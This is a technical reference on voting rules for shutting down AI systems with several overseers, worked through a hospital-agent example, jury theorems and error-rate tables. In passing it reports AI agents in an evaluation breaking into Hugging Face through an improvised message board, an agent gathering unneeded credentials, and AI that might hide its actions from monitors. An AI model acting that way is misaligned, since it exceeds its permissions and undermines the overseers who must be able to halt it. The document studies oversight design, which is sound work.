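# Veto Rules for Shutdown Authority Among Several Overseers

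## What a stop rule settles and the two ways it can fail

When several people or organisations share the power to switch off an AI system, they need a *stop rule* that sets how many of them must agree to do so. Any person, body or automated monitor with a vote under the rule is an *overseer*. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces how railways and chemical plants worked out who may stop what, starting in the nineteenth century. For AI systems, this question is a few years old and mostly open.

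Suppose an AI agent, a model that can use tools and accounts to carry out long tasks by itself, maintains software for a group of hospitals. Three overseers watch it: an on-call engineer at the company that runs it, a member of that company's safety team, and an outside evaluator. One evening the agent starts collecting login credentials that its task does not obviously require. The evaluator votes to halt it. The other two read the same logs, conclude that the credentials belong to a backup job, and vote to leave it running.

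What happens next depends on how many of the three overseers must vote to stop the agent. If one vote is enough, the agent halts; if two or three are required, it carries on. The company has to choose the rule before that evening, without knowing which overseer will turn out to be right.

### Why one hand on the switch may not be enough

An *off-switch* is any mechanism that halts the AI system, whether or not it is a literal switch. Laws and newspapers usually call it a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes options at every level from the hardware up, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre, or blocking one network address or many. Where a company controls the servers, the engineering is easy. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation says of the local case in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*

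Giving the cable to one competent person is risky because that person may misjudge the situation, be asleep, or be under someone else's control.

OpenAI appears to have misjudged whether to stop an evaluation in the summer of 2026, while it was testing its models' hacking ability. On June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, agents in the company's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI halted the evaluations on July 19, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* recounts, twenty-two days after the alert. The June decision still looks wrong, though it may have done less harm than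 it seems, because a halt then would have helped only if OpenAI had also closed the security hole before starting again.

The same incident shows how overseers can be absent from a vote because they don't know one is needed. The monitoring failed to alert the researchers who were running the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the company learned of the break-in about a week late. Even a well-informed overseer gets tired, because emergency oversight rarely demands action and, as Perez notes, vigilance decays when a person watches such a process. *Human Control* (2023), a formal treatment of shutdown, concedes that a scheme in which the AI waits for a human's order to shut down needs constant supervision, which may be impractical.

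Capture includes bribes, stolen passwords and conflicts of interest. The person who can stop the AI may work for the firm that loses money when it stops, and Vermeer thinks incentives discourage using a kill switch even where building one is trivial. Outsiders can also capture the power to stop the AI. Perez reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A *compromised overseer* is one whose vote someone else controls or who votes in bad faith.

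Having several overseers can also help when none of them fails. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, points out that two groups with different aims may each be willing to risk public safety to pursue those aims. Both would suffer if the gamble went wrong, so putting both in charge means that two groups represent the interest in public safety. The agenda suggests that every member of a diverse governing committee should be able to start a shutdown, but it warns that a bigger group can make it less clear who is responsible.

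An escalator accident shows why that warning should be taken seriously. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the moving steps pulled his shirt tight around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Perez, who recounts the accident, stresses that pressing the button required no permission. Every rider had the authority to stop the escalator alone, but none did. After the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people about the buttons, the same escalator trapped a second rider, and someone stopped it within about two minutes.

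### Three rules, two errors

Most of the rules worth discussing are *k-of-n rules*, under which the AI halts when at least k of the n overseers vote to stop. With k = 1 this is an *any-single stop*, and the evaluator can halt the hospital agent alone. With k = n it is a *unanimous stop*, and the agent keeps running until the engineer and the safety colleague also vote to stop. Any value in between gives a *quorum stop*, which with three overseers can only be 2-of-3. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* mentions both extremes, full consensus for some systems and unilateral authority for others, but doesn't specify which systems should get which.

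A *false stop* halts an AI that the overseers should have left running. A *missed stop* is a failure to halt one that they should have halted.

Lowering k reduces missed stops but increases false stops, and raising it does the opposite. If the overseers' votes are held fixed, any evening that halts the agent under 2-of-3 also halts it under 1-of-3, while an evening with exactly one stop vote, as in the example, halts it only under 1-of-3. A lower threshold therefore keeps every stop that the higher one would have produced and adds some. Each added stop either prevents a missed stop or is a new false stop. No choice of k reduces both errors, and the size of the tradeoff depends on the overseers' error rates. This argument assumes that people vote the same way under every rule, but an overseer who knows that a single vote halts everything may hesitate longer before casting it.

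All this depends on what "should" means. *Human Control* gives an exact test, under which the AI should shut down when, given what the human can observe, the expected value to the human of leaving it running is lower than that of having it off. The paper calls a system that always does so "shutdown aligned". By this test, the June 27 decision could have been reasonable given what the on-call staff knew and still have turned out badly. For counting errors, it is simpler to go by the facts and record a missed stop whenever an AI dangerous enough to halt kept running, even if everyone acted sensibly.

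The paper's definition is also one-sided because it doesn't limit how often a system shuts down unnecessarily, and the paper explicitly allows for "over-cautious" systems. An AI that switched itself off every morning would meet the definition. Anyone who judged stop rules by that standard alone would always pick the any-single stop and would never learn how many unnecessary shutdowns it caused.

False stops can do real harm. An escalator's emergency stop is abrupt enough to injure riders, and Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority kept quiet about its buttons for fear of pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when clothing caught in an escalator. Hiding the buttons had reduced false stops but slowed rescues. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* raises the possibility that parties sharing an AI system stop it so often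 that it becomes useless and nobody wants to share it. And once a society depends on a system, a malicious actor could gain power over it just by threatening to switch the system off.

Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. This is decent evidence that harmful systems often keep running, but it overstates missed stops because some of those systems could not have been stopped. The bigger problem is that a database of harms will rarely include an AI that somebody halted for no good reason, since usually nothing happens as a result. The figure is therefore no evidence of how common false stops are, and it can't show which error is more common in practice.

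### "Veto" can mean two opposite things

What an overseer's veto blocks depends on the default, which is what the AI does when the overseers do nothing.

If the hospital agent runs until stopped and all three overseers must agree to stop it, any one of them can keep it running, so the engineer has a veto over stopping. If the agent instead runs only while all three authorise it, any one of them can stop it by withholding authorisation, so the evaluator has a veto over running. Both arrangements can be called "requiring unanimity", but they give opposite results in the example.

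Any rule of one kind converts into a rule of the other. Say that s of the n overseers want the AI off, so that n − s are content for it to run. A k-of-n stop rule halts the AI when s is at least k, and that is the same as saying that n − s is at most n − k. So the AI keeps running only while at least n − k + 1 overseers authorise it. With three overseers:

| Votes needed to stop, if the AI runs by default | Authorisations needed to run, if the AI is off by default | Who can halt it | Who can keep it running |
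|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (any-single stop) | 3 of 3 | any one overseer | all three together |
| 2 of 3 (quorum stop) | 2 of 3 | any two | any two |
| 3 of 3 (unanimous stop) | 1 of 3 | all three together | any one overseer |

Requiring two votes to stop an agent is equivalent to requiring two authorisations to run it only if all three overseers vote. Suppose the evaluator wants the agent halted, the engineer wants it running, and the safety colleague is on a plane. If stopping takes two votes, the agent runs, because only one person has voted to stop it. If running takes two authorisations, the agent halts, because only one person has authorised it. The first rule in effect counts the absent colleague as a vote to run, and the second as a vote to halt. An absence therefore makes the agent more likely to run when it should halt under the first rule, and to halt when it should run under the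 second. A designer can also treat silence differently from an explicit vote. For example, one stop vote might halt the agent at once, while silence halts it only after two overseers have been quiet for an hour.

A *dead man's switch* halts the AI when authorisations lapse. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, sketches one in Hall's article, in which each data-centre chip operates only if it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a version in detail. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each holding a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To top up its allowance, a circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who returns a signed licence valid only for that number. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero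 the circuit stops doing some essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, behind shielding and without an internet connection, but a chip that receives no new licences will stop working wherever it is.

The drawback is exposure to false stops. A cut cable is enough to keep licences from arriving, and if an attacker destroyed every signing key, the chips would stay off. To guard against a cut cable, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, but then an authoriser who wants the chips off the same day may have to wait for the current licences to run out. To guard against key theft, he proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together. By the conversion above, any group large enough to block that quorum can switch the chips off by not signing.

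*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers much the same cases with states as the overseers. The chips it describes lock down unless they receive regular updates. If every approving state must sign each update, any one of them can shut down the whole industry by refusing, and could use that power to extract concessions from the rest. One remedy is to let a single state's signature extend the old rules, but then one state could secretly extend them for its own data centres even after all the states had agreed on stricter ones. If two of three states must sign, any two can make demands of the third. The paper also treats keeping the single-state veto as a serious option, because AI development would then need the consent of every major party.

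### Who votes, how many, and whether anything happens

People arguing about kill switches tend to conflate three questions: who may vote, how many votes a shutdown takes, and whether anyone can carry out the order. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified.

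Requiring the right number of votes does little good if the voters are not independent. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares versions of the same two-of-three approval rule. When the approvers recover lost credentials through a shared process, one party can control all the votes needed for approval, but when each approver has independent control, approval requires more than one party.

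A valid vote also does not switch anything off by itself. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of an off-switch the "intervention owner", who may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. If the hospital agent runs on a cloud provider's machines, its three overseers can vote unanimously and still need the provider to act. In Perez's incidents where a stop was possible in principle but did not happen, what was missing was mostly technical capacity for physical harms and for agents, and mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms. A better voting rule would not have supplied the technical capacity. This reference covers who votes and how many votes it takes, and it mostly assumes that a valid order works.

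Earlier work offers little guidance on how many votes a shutdown should require. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists about 400 open questions. Its "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work across the world, which is far broader than a switch for one system. Two of its questions still apply unchanged: which parties are best placed to control the switch, and what balance of false positives (false stops) to false negatives (missed stops) is right. Barnett and Scher observe that false alarms could be costly and that pressing the switch too late could be fatal, but they leave the balance open.

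The next sections cover the arithmetic of each rule's errors, then the corrections for errors that overseers share, votes that depend on other votes, and compromised overseers. Later sections cover the record of two-person rules and safety trip systems, separate rules for pausing and restarting, the conditions under which an AI would accept a stop, the legal powers that exist in 2026, and how to choose a rule for a given case.

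## Calculating each rule's errors and choosing the number of votes

A company that knows how often each of its overseers is wrong can calculate how often each stop rule will fail. Mathematicians have done this kind of calculation for juries since the eighteenth century. Their most famous result favours a simple majority, which would be 2-of-3 for the hospital agent's three overseers, but only under conditions that an off-switch rarely meets.

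### Condorcet's case for the majority

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows, counting only odd-sized groups to avoid ties. If each overseer is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2%, and a majority of eleven 98.8%.

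The theorem compares large majorities with small ones, not majority rule with other rules. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) proves that majority rule makes the fewest errors in the special case where the voters are equally skilled and the two possible states of the world are equally likely beforehand. Each vote is then equally strong evidence for its side, so the side with more votes is more likely to be correct.

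An off-switch is different because the agent is harmless on most evenings, so the two states are far from equally likely. Making the fewest errors is also the wrong aim if a missed stop lets the agent leak patients' records while a false stop only delays a backup. And overseers may be better at recognising a harmless agent than a dangerous one.

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) shows that majority rule is still optimal for equally skilled voters whenever the difference in likelihood happens to cancel the difference in harm. This would happen if harmless evenings were 99 times as common as dangerous ones and a missed stop did 99 times as much harm as a false one.

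The weakest assumption is that overseers err independently. Secret ballots don't guarantee this because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who see the same evidence can all be misled by it without speaking to each other. The figures below are still based on that assumption, as a baseline that a designer can correct for shared errors.

### The errors of each rule

An overseer's *detection rate*, d, is the chance that the overseer votes to stop the AI when it should be stopped. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the chance that the overseer votes to stop the AI when it should be left running. An overseer who votes at random has d equal to f, and a useful one has d well above f. Because d and f are separate rates for the two states, the overseers' votes have to be independent within each state. This means that once we know whether the AI should be stopped, one overseer's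 vote gives no information about another's.

With j for the number of stop votes and C(n, j) for the number of ways to pick j overseers out of n, a k-of-n rule has these error rates:

chance of a missed stop = Σ C(n, j) dʲ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to k − 1

chance of a false stop = Σ C(n, j) fʲ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k to n

Suppose each of the hospital agent's three overseers catches 80% of dangerous situations and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless ones, so d = 0.8 and f = 0.05. If the agent is dangerous, all three overlook it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Exactly one votes to stop with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.2², or 9.6%. Any-single stop therefore misses 0.8% of dangerous cases, and 2-of-3 misses 10.4%. The last two columns of the table are for an agent that is dangerous in 1% of reviews, or 10 in every 1,000.

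| Rule | Missed stops, if the AI is dangerous | False stops, if it is harmless | Missed stops per 1,000 reviews | False stops per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 20% | 5% | 2.0 | 50 |
| Any-single stop (1-of-3) | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.08 | 141 |
| Quorum stop (2-of-3) | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 7 |
| Unanimous stop (3-of-3) | 48.8% | 0.01% | 4.9 | 0.1 |

The 2-of-3 rule makes both errors less often than a lone overseer. The any-single and unanimous rules each make one error much less often than a lone overseer and the other much more often. Unanimity looks particularly bad here, since three decent overseers who must all agree fail to halt a dangerous agent almost half the time.

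If the overseers review a harmless agent once a day, a false-stop rate of 14.3% means that any-single stop will halt it about 52 times a year. The chance of at least one false stop is 79% within ten days and 99% within thirty. The company should expect two or three false stops a year under 2-of-3, and one in about 22 years under unanimity. If 1% of reviews involve danger, about fourteen of every fifteen halts under any-single stop would be false, and the hospitals' staff might learn to restart the agent without reading the reason.

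More frequent reviews make this worse. If the overseers vote every hour, any-single stop halts a harmless agent more than three times a day.

### Setting the threshold from costs

To choose between the rules, the company has to say how bad each error is. Let M be the loss from a missed stop and F the loss from a false stop, each measured against the outcome of a correct decision. Let π be the share of reviews in which the agent is dangerous.

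Suppose j particular overseers vote to stop and the other n − j vote to leave the agent running. A dangerous agent produces this pattern with probability dʲ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ and a harmless one with probability fʲ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ. If the rule leaves the agent running on this pattern, the expected loss is π × dʲ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ × M. If the rule halts it, the expected loss is (1 − π) × fʲ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ × F. Halting is at least as good when the first loss is at least as large as the second. Rearranged, that condition is:

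(d/f)ʲ × ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ ((1 − π)/π) × (F/M)

The left side is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable these votes are if the agent is dangerous than if it is harmless. The right side depends only on how rare danger is and how bad the two kinds of error are relative to each other. The likelihood ratio grows with every extra stop vote as long as d exceeds f, so the best k is the smallest number of stop votes that satisfies the inequality.

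For the hospital agent, each stop vote multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.05, or 16, and each vote to leave it running multiplies the ratio by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. With danger in 1% of reviews:

| Stop votes out of three | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the agent is dangerous, given the votes | Halting is worthwhile if a missed stop costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.01% | 10,600 times a false stop |
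| 1 | 0.71 | 0.7% | 140 times |
| 2 | 54 | 35% | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 4,096 | 98% | 0.02 times |

Letting any single overseer stop the system is best when a missed stop is more than about 140 times as harmful as a false one. Requiring two of three votes is best when that ratio is between about 1.8 and 140, and requiring unanimity is best when it is below about 1.8.

One stop vote against two votes to continue lowers the probability of danger from 1% before the vote to 0.7%, because the two votes to continue outweigh the one to stop. A company that halts the agent on the evaluator's vote alone may still be right, but its reason has to be that a 0.7% chance of this particular harm is too high.

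At the top end of the table, if a missed stop is more than about 10,600 times as bad as a false one, the company should halt the agent even when nobody votes to stop, which means it shouldn't run the agent. Nitzan and Paroush prove more generally that prior odds and payoffs can be so lopsided that a decision-maker does best to consult nobody. At the bottom end, if a missed stop is less than about a fortieth as bad as a false one, even three stop votes wouldn't justify halting.

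M must be the harm from missing the danger at this review, which may be less than the harm of the full disaster. If the agent is slowly collecting passwords and the overseers will look again tomorrow, a miss today allows one more day of collecting. But if it could copy the patient database in ten minutes, the full harm could happen before the next review. Frequent reviews therefore favour a higher threshold. A new danger that arises on about one day in 100 arises in only about one hour in 2,400, so moving from daily to hourly reviews raises the cutoff for any-single stop from 140 to roughly 3,400. If the harm is gradual, a miss also adds only an hour's harm. Frequent reviews don't help with harm that is fast and irreversible.

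*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested cost-based thresholds on panels drawn from 28 language models. The models voted on whether to accept claims, mathematical solutions, code and answers whose correctness the researchers already knew. Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates on half the items, chose a threshold for each panel, and measured the losses on the other half. Majority rule lost 60.25 points on their scale. Choosing the threshold by cost, while still treating the votes as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for shared errors reduced it to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from choosing the threshold by cost instead of using majority rule.

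Their tests covered moderate stakes, equivalent to a missed stop being about 25 to 400 times as bad as a false one if 1% of reviews involve danger. That range includes 140, the ratio at which the hospital's best rule changes, but the tests provide little evidence about catastrophes.

### How far the inputs can move

The false-alarm rate is the easiest input to estimate. Nearly every review concerns a harmless agent, so the company can count stop votes over a few ordinary months.

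The detection rate is harder to estimate because it requires staged incidents. If the company runs twenty drills and an overseer catches sixteen, the estimate is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If all three overseers were at the low end, the cutoff between 2-of-3 and any-single stop would fall from 140 to about 44. At the high end, it would rise to about 760. Real dangers may also be harder to spot than staged ones, especially if the AI is trying to hide what it is doing.

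Better overseers weaken the case for letting one of them halt the agent alone. When an overseer who rarely misses problems sees nothing wrong, that is good evidence that nothing is wrong, so two votes to continue count for more against a lone stop vote. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) find a related pattern in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, a study of how organisations should vote on projects. When individuals make both kinds of error equally often, the best rule moves closer to a majority as their judgment improves.

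People will argue about the base rate and the cost ratio. For d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, this table shows the ratio of the cost of a missed stop to the cost of a false stop at which each rule is best.

| Danger is present in | 2-of-3 is best between | Any-single stop is best between | Better not to run the AI above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 review in 10 | 0.17 and 13 | 13 and 960 | 960 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.8 and 140 | 140 and 10,600 | 10,600 |
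| 1 in 1,000 | 19 and 1,400 | 1,400 and 107,000 | 107,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 190 and 14,000 | 14,000 and 1.1 million | 1.1 million |

Making danger ten times rarer raises every cutoff about tenfold, because the inequality depends only on the odds of danger multiplied by the cost ratio. Two people can therefore disagree about both numbers and still agree on the rule. With these overseers, each rule stays best while the product changes by a factor of up to 76. A company that thinks danger is present in 1% of reviews and that a missed stop costs 1,000 times as much as a false one should choose any-single stop. That rule remains best unless danger is rarer than about 1 in 710 reviews, when 2-of-3 becomes better, or more common than about 1 in 10, when the company shouldn't run the agent.

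For catastrophic harm, a factor of 76 is narrow, because informed people's estimates of the odds can differ by a factor of a thousand, enough to move the choice by one or two rules. Li and Hai suggest estimating the odds from past cases that someone has judged, or from a calibrated model of how common bad cases are, but there are no such past cases for an AI that might cause mass deaths. When inputs are uncertain, they advise plotting each rule's expected loss as a straight line against the cost-weighted odds, finding where the lines cross, and seeing which rules are best somewhere within the range of estimates. If only one rule is best across the range, the exact numbers don't affect the choice.

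If several rules remain, a company can compare how much it would lose by choosing the wrong one. Suppose 1% of reviews involve danger, and losses are measured over 1,000 reviews in units of one false stop. If a missed stop is 20 times as bad as a false one, any-single stop loses 143 units and 2-of-3 loses 28. If it is 1,000 times as bad, any-single stop loses 221 and 2-of-3 loses 1,047. A company that thinks the two figures equally likely should pick any-single stop, since wrongly choosing it would lose an extra 115 units, while wrongly choosing 2-of-3 would lose an extra 826. A company that minimises its expected loss should use the average of the ratios it considers possible, and the largest ratio usually affects that average most. Uncertainty about how bad a missed stop would be is therefore a reason to require fewer votes.

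If M is large enough, then by this calculation it is better not to run the AI at all than to run it under any-single stop. The argument that a catastrophe would be infinitely bad therefore supports not running the AI, rather than any-single stop. Defending any-single stop requires believing that the risk is large enough to justify many false stops but small enough to justify running the system. That position is coherent, but it needs a rough estimate of the risk, not just the claim that extinction is very bad.

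### Adding overseers, and arranging them in a chain

A bigger panel can reduce both errors. If the company adds two overseers as good as the first three and requires two votes, this 2-of-5 rule misses 0.7% of dangerous cases and falsely stops 2.3% of harmless ones. Any-single stop with three overseers misses slightly more dangerous cases and has six times as many false stops.

The best threshold usually rises as the panel grows, but Sah and Stiglitz show that it rises by less than the number of people added. In the example where missed stops are 1,000 times as bad as false stops, the best threshold goes from one of three to two of five. A company that doubles the number of overseers while still letting any one of them stop the system is changing its rule in practice, because false stops become more frequent.

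Sah and Stiglitz observe that if evaluations cost nothing, an organisation could reach perfect decisions just by adding evaluators. In practice, people's limited time restricts the size of the panel. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, model the choice between giving one person plenty of time and splitting the same time between three people. Each person starts at 50% accuracy and improves steadily with study. If the full time would bring one person to 80%, three people with a third of it each would reach only 60%, and a majority of them would be right 65% of the time. In this model, the three never do better than the one unless they learn more than twice as fast as a person working alone, for instance because they share what they find. Three overseers who each skim the agent's logs for five minutes may therefore be less accurate than one who reads them for fifteen.

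The order in which overseers look at a case also matters. In Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, and again in the 1988 paper, the two economists compare organisations that approve or reject projects. For an off-switch, "approve" means "let the AI run". In what they call a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, so anyone can block it. That is any-single stop. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead as soon as one unit approves it, so only a rejection by every unit blocks it. That is unanimous stop. (Readers who go back to the literature should ignore the labels "Type I" and "Type II". Sah and Stiglitz use Type I for rejecting a good project, and Li and Hai use it for accepting a bad one.)

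Both forms work when the overseers review a case one after another, which can save a lot of effort. Suppose the on-call engineer looks at the hospital agent first and passes the case to the safety colleague only if the agent seems to need stopping, and the colleague passes it to the evaluator on the same condition. Most harmless cases end with the engineer, and an average case takes about 1.07 reviews instead of 3. But the agent halts only if all three want it halted, so this is a unanimous stop rule, and it misses 48.8% of dangerous cases. Plenty of organisations would adopt it as an ordinary escalation procedure without thinking of it as a voting rule. OpenAI's handling of the alert in June 2026 has the same weakness, because a decision by on-call staff to let the evaluation run was enough to keep it running.

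In the opposite chain, each overseer must clear the agent before the next one looks. This chain has the same error rates as the rule that lets any single overseer stop the agent. It saves almost no reviews, because harmless cases usually reach every overseer, and the average is about 2.8 reviews per case.

Reviewing in sequence also takes longer. Sah and Stiglitz assume that every approved project waits for its evaluations, which makes the hierarchy slowest and a committee voting simultaneously fastest. This fits an AI that stays off until the overseers clear it. If the AI keeps running during the review, the delay that matters is how long a dangerous AI runs before it is halted. A chain with any-single stop halts the AI as soon as one overseer objects, while an escalation chain halts it only after the last overseer has agreed. The escalation chain therefore misses more dangers and acts more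 slowly on those it catches.

A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that organisations at either extreme, hierarchy or polyarchy, are usually using a suboptimal system. The hospital example supports this conclusion for larger panels. With five overseers and danger in 1% of reviews, any-single stop becomes the best rule only when a missed stop is more than about 3,150 times as harmful as a false one.

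### When overseers differ in skill

A k-of-n rule counts every vote equally, which wastes information if the evaluator is much more accurate than the other two. Nitzan and Paroush derive the best rule for voters of unequal skill. If voter i is right with probability pᵢ, their vote should have weight ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), the logarithm of the odds that they are right. The group adds up the weights on each side, adjusts for the prior odds and how bad each kind of error would be, and picks the side with the larger total. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses gets zero.

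*On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives the example of a panel with two experts who are right 90% of the time and three novices who are right 60% of the time. Following one expert gives the right answer 90% of the time. A simple majority of all five does worse, at 87.7%, because the novices can outvote the experts. A weighted vote does best, at 92.7%. The experts decide if they agree, and otherwise the novices break the tie.

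Nitzan and Paroush assume that each voter is equally good at recognising both states. Overseers with separate detection and false-alarm rates need two weights, which are the logarithms of the factors in the likelihood ratio. A stop vote counts ln(d/f) towards halting, and a vote to continue counts ln((1 − f)/(1 − d)) against it. For the original three overseers, the weights are 2.8 and 1.6, so two votes to continue slightly outweigh one stop vote.

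Suppose that the evaluator catches 90% of dangers with a 2% false-alarm rate, while the engineer and the safety colleague each catch 60% with a 5% false-alarm rate. If danger is present in 1% of reviews, the evaluator's vote alone justifies a halt when a missed stop is more than about 12 times as bad as a false one. A lone vote from either colleague justifies a halt only when a missed stop is more than about 190 times as bad. Between those figures, the best rule is that the evaluator can halt the agent alone and the other two can halt it together. No k-of-n rule does this, but the overseers can apply it without logarithms by giving the evaluator two votes and the others one each, and halting the agent at two votes. This rule misses 6.4% of dangerous cases and falsely stops 2.2% of harmless ones. By comparison, 2-of-3 would miss 20.8% of dangerous cases, and letting any one overseer halt the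 agent would falsely stop 11.6% of harmless ones.

But someone has to measure each person's skill, and the twenty drills described earlier leave a wide margin of error. Knowing only the panel's average skill isn't enough. Arrhenius and Markström give the example of a three-member panel with an average accuracy of 70%. If all three members are right 70% of the time, a majority is right 78% of the time, but if two are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, a majority is always right.

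Romaniega Sancho also points out that the optimal weights turn negative for anyone who does worse than chance, so that person's vote is counted backwards. With an off-switch, such an overseer's call to halt would make the AI more likely to keep running. For voting in general, Romaniega Sancho proposes keeping every weight within fixed positive limits. A company that chooses its own overseers can replace the person instead. Where a law or contract guarantees the seat, limited weights are probably better, and the rough two-one-one split is safer than weights calculated to two decimal places from a few drills.

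## Correcting for shared errors and for votes that depend on other votes

The error rates calculated so far assume that overseers make mistakes independently and that each votes according to their own reading of the evidence, but either assumption can fail. The hospital agent's engineer and safety colleague read the same logs, so a gap in the logs misleads them both. And an overseer who considers how the others will vote can have good reason to vote against their own reading.

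### What a shared mistake does to each rule

Suppose all three overseers rely on one automated summary of the agent's activity in 10% of reviews, and so share a single judgement. In the other 90% they judge independently. When the agent is dangerous, the shared judgement is wrong 20% of the time, the same rate as for a single overseer. Any-single stop therefore misses 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.7%, of dangerous cases, compared with 0.8% when the overseers are fully independent.

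With unanimous stop, shared errors instead increase false stops. When overseers err independently, the rule halts a harmless agent in only about one review in 8,000. With the same amount of sharing as before, it does so in about one in 200. Li and Hai prove that, in general, the more errors overseers share, the less any-single stop protects against missed stops and the less unanimous stop protects against false ones. If the overseers always share one judgement, every rule performs like a lone overseer.

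Adding overseers does little to correct shared errors. In the example, 10% of reviews depend on a shared judgement, which fails in 20% of them, so missed stops cannot fall below 2% however many overseers can halt the agent. A fourth overseer who relies on the same summary would cut missed stops from 2.7% to 2.1% but raise false stops from 13% to 17%. With three overseers, halving the number of reviews that depend on the summary would cut missed stops to 1.8% and keep false stops below 14%.

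Sharing also changes what agreement is worth. If danger is present in 1% of reviews, three independent stop votes make it 98% likely that the agent is dangerous. With 10% sharing the figure is only 52%, since the three votes may be one false alarm counted three times. A split vote keeps its old meaning, because overseers who had shared a judgement would not have split. The cost ratios at which the company should switch from one rule to another therefore stay where they were. The ratio above which it shouldn't run the agent at all drops from about 10,600 to about 3,150. (This tidy result depends on sharing being all or nothing. If the overseers' errors overlap only partly, the other cutoffs can move too.)

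Li and Hai also describe how, if overseers err together more on dangerous cases than on harmless ones, a unanimous vote to continue can indicate more danger than a vote with a little dissent. For example, twenty overseers might each have a 5% false-alarm rate and judge harmless agents independently, but share one judgement in 10% of dangerous cases. A harmless agent will then normally draw about one false alarm. A dangerous agent will usually draw about sixteen alarms, or none if the shared judgement is wrong. The chance of danger is therefore 0.06% when no overseer raises an alarm, and practically zero when exactly one does. No k-of-n rule can take account of this, because an extra stop vote can only push such a rule towards halting.

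A company can look for shared errors in its ordinary records. Over a year of daily reviews, three independent overseers should almost never all raise a false alarm on the same day, but with 10% sharing they will do so about twice. Staged drills provide much weaker evidence. In twenty drills, the chance that all three overseers miss the same drill at least once is 15% without sharing and 42% with 10% sharing. However, false alarms only show how often errors are shared on harmless days, and the company mostly cares about dangerous ones.

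### Why a bigger majority stops helping

Overseers usually share some of their errors but not all. In Li and Hai's model, each overseer's score for a case combines a component that all overseers share with a component of their own. The *latent correlation*, ρ, is the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from the shared component. An overseer judges correctly when their score falls on the right side of a cutoff, chosen so that each overseer is right with probability p.

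In a very large group the private components cancel out. The majority then goes wrong whenever the shared component is bad enough to mislead a typical overseer, and for p above one half and ρ above zero its error rate approaches:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For overseers who are right 80% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84. If ρ is 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives 1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is 11.7%. A lone overseer is wrong 20% of the time, so a majority vote among infinitely many overseers removes less than half of the error. With eleven independent overseers, a majority vote would be wrong 1.2% of the time.

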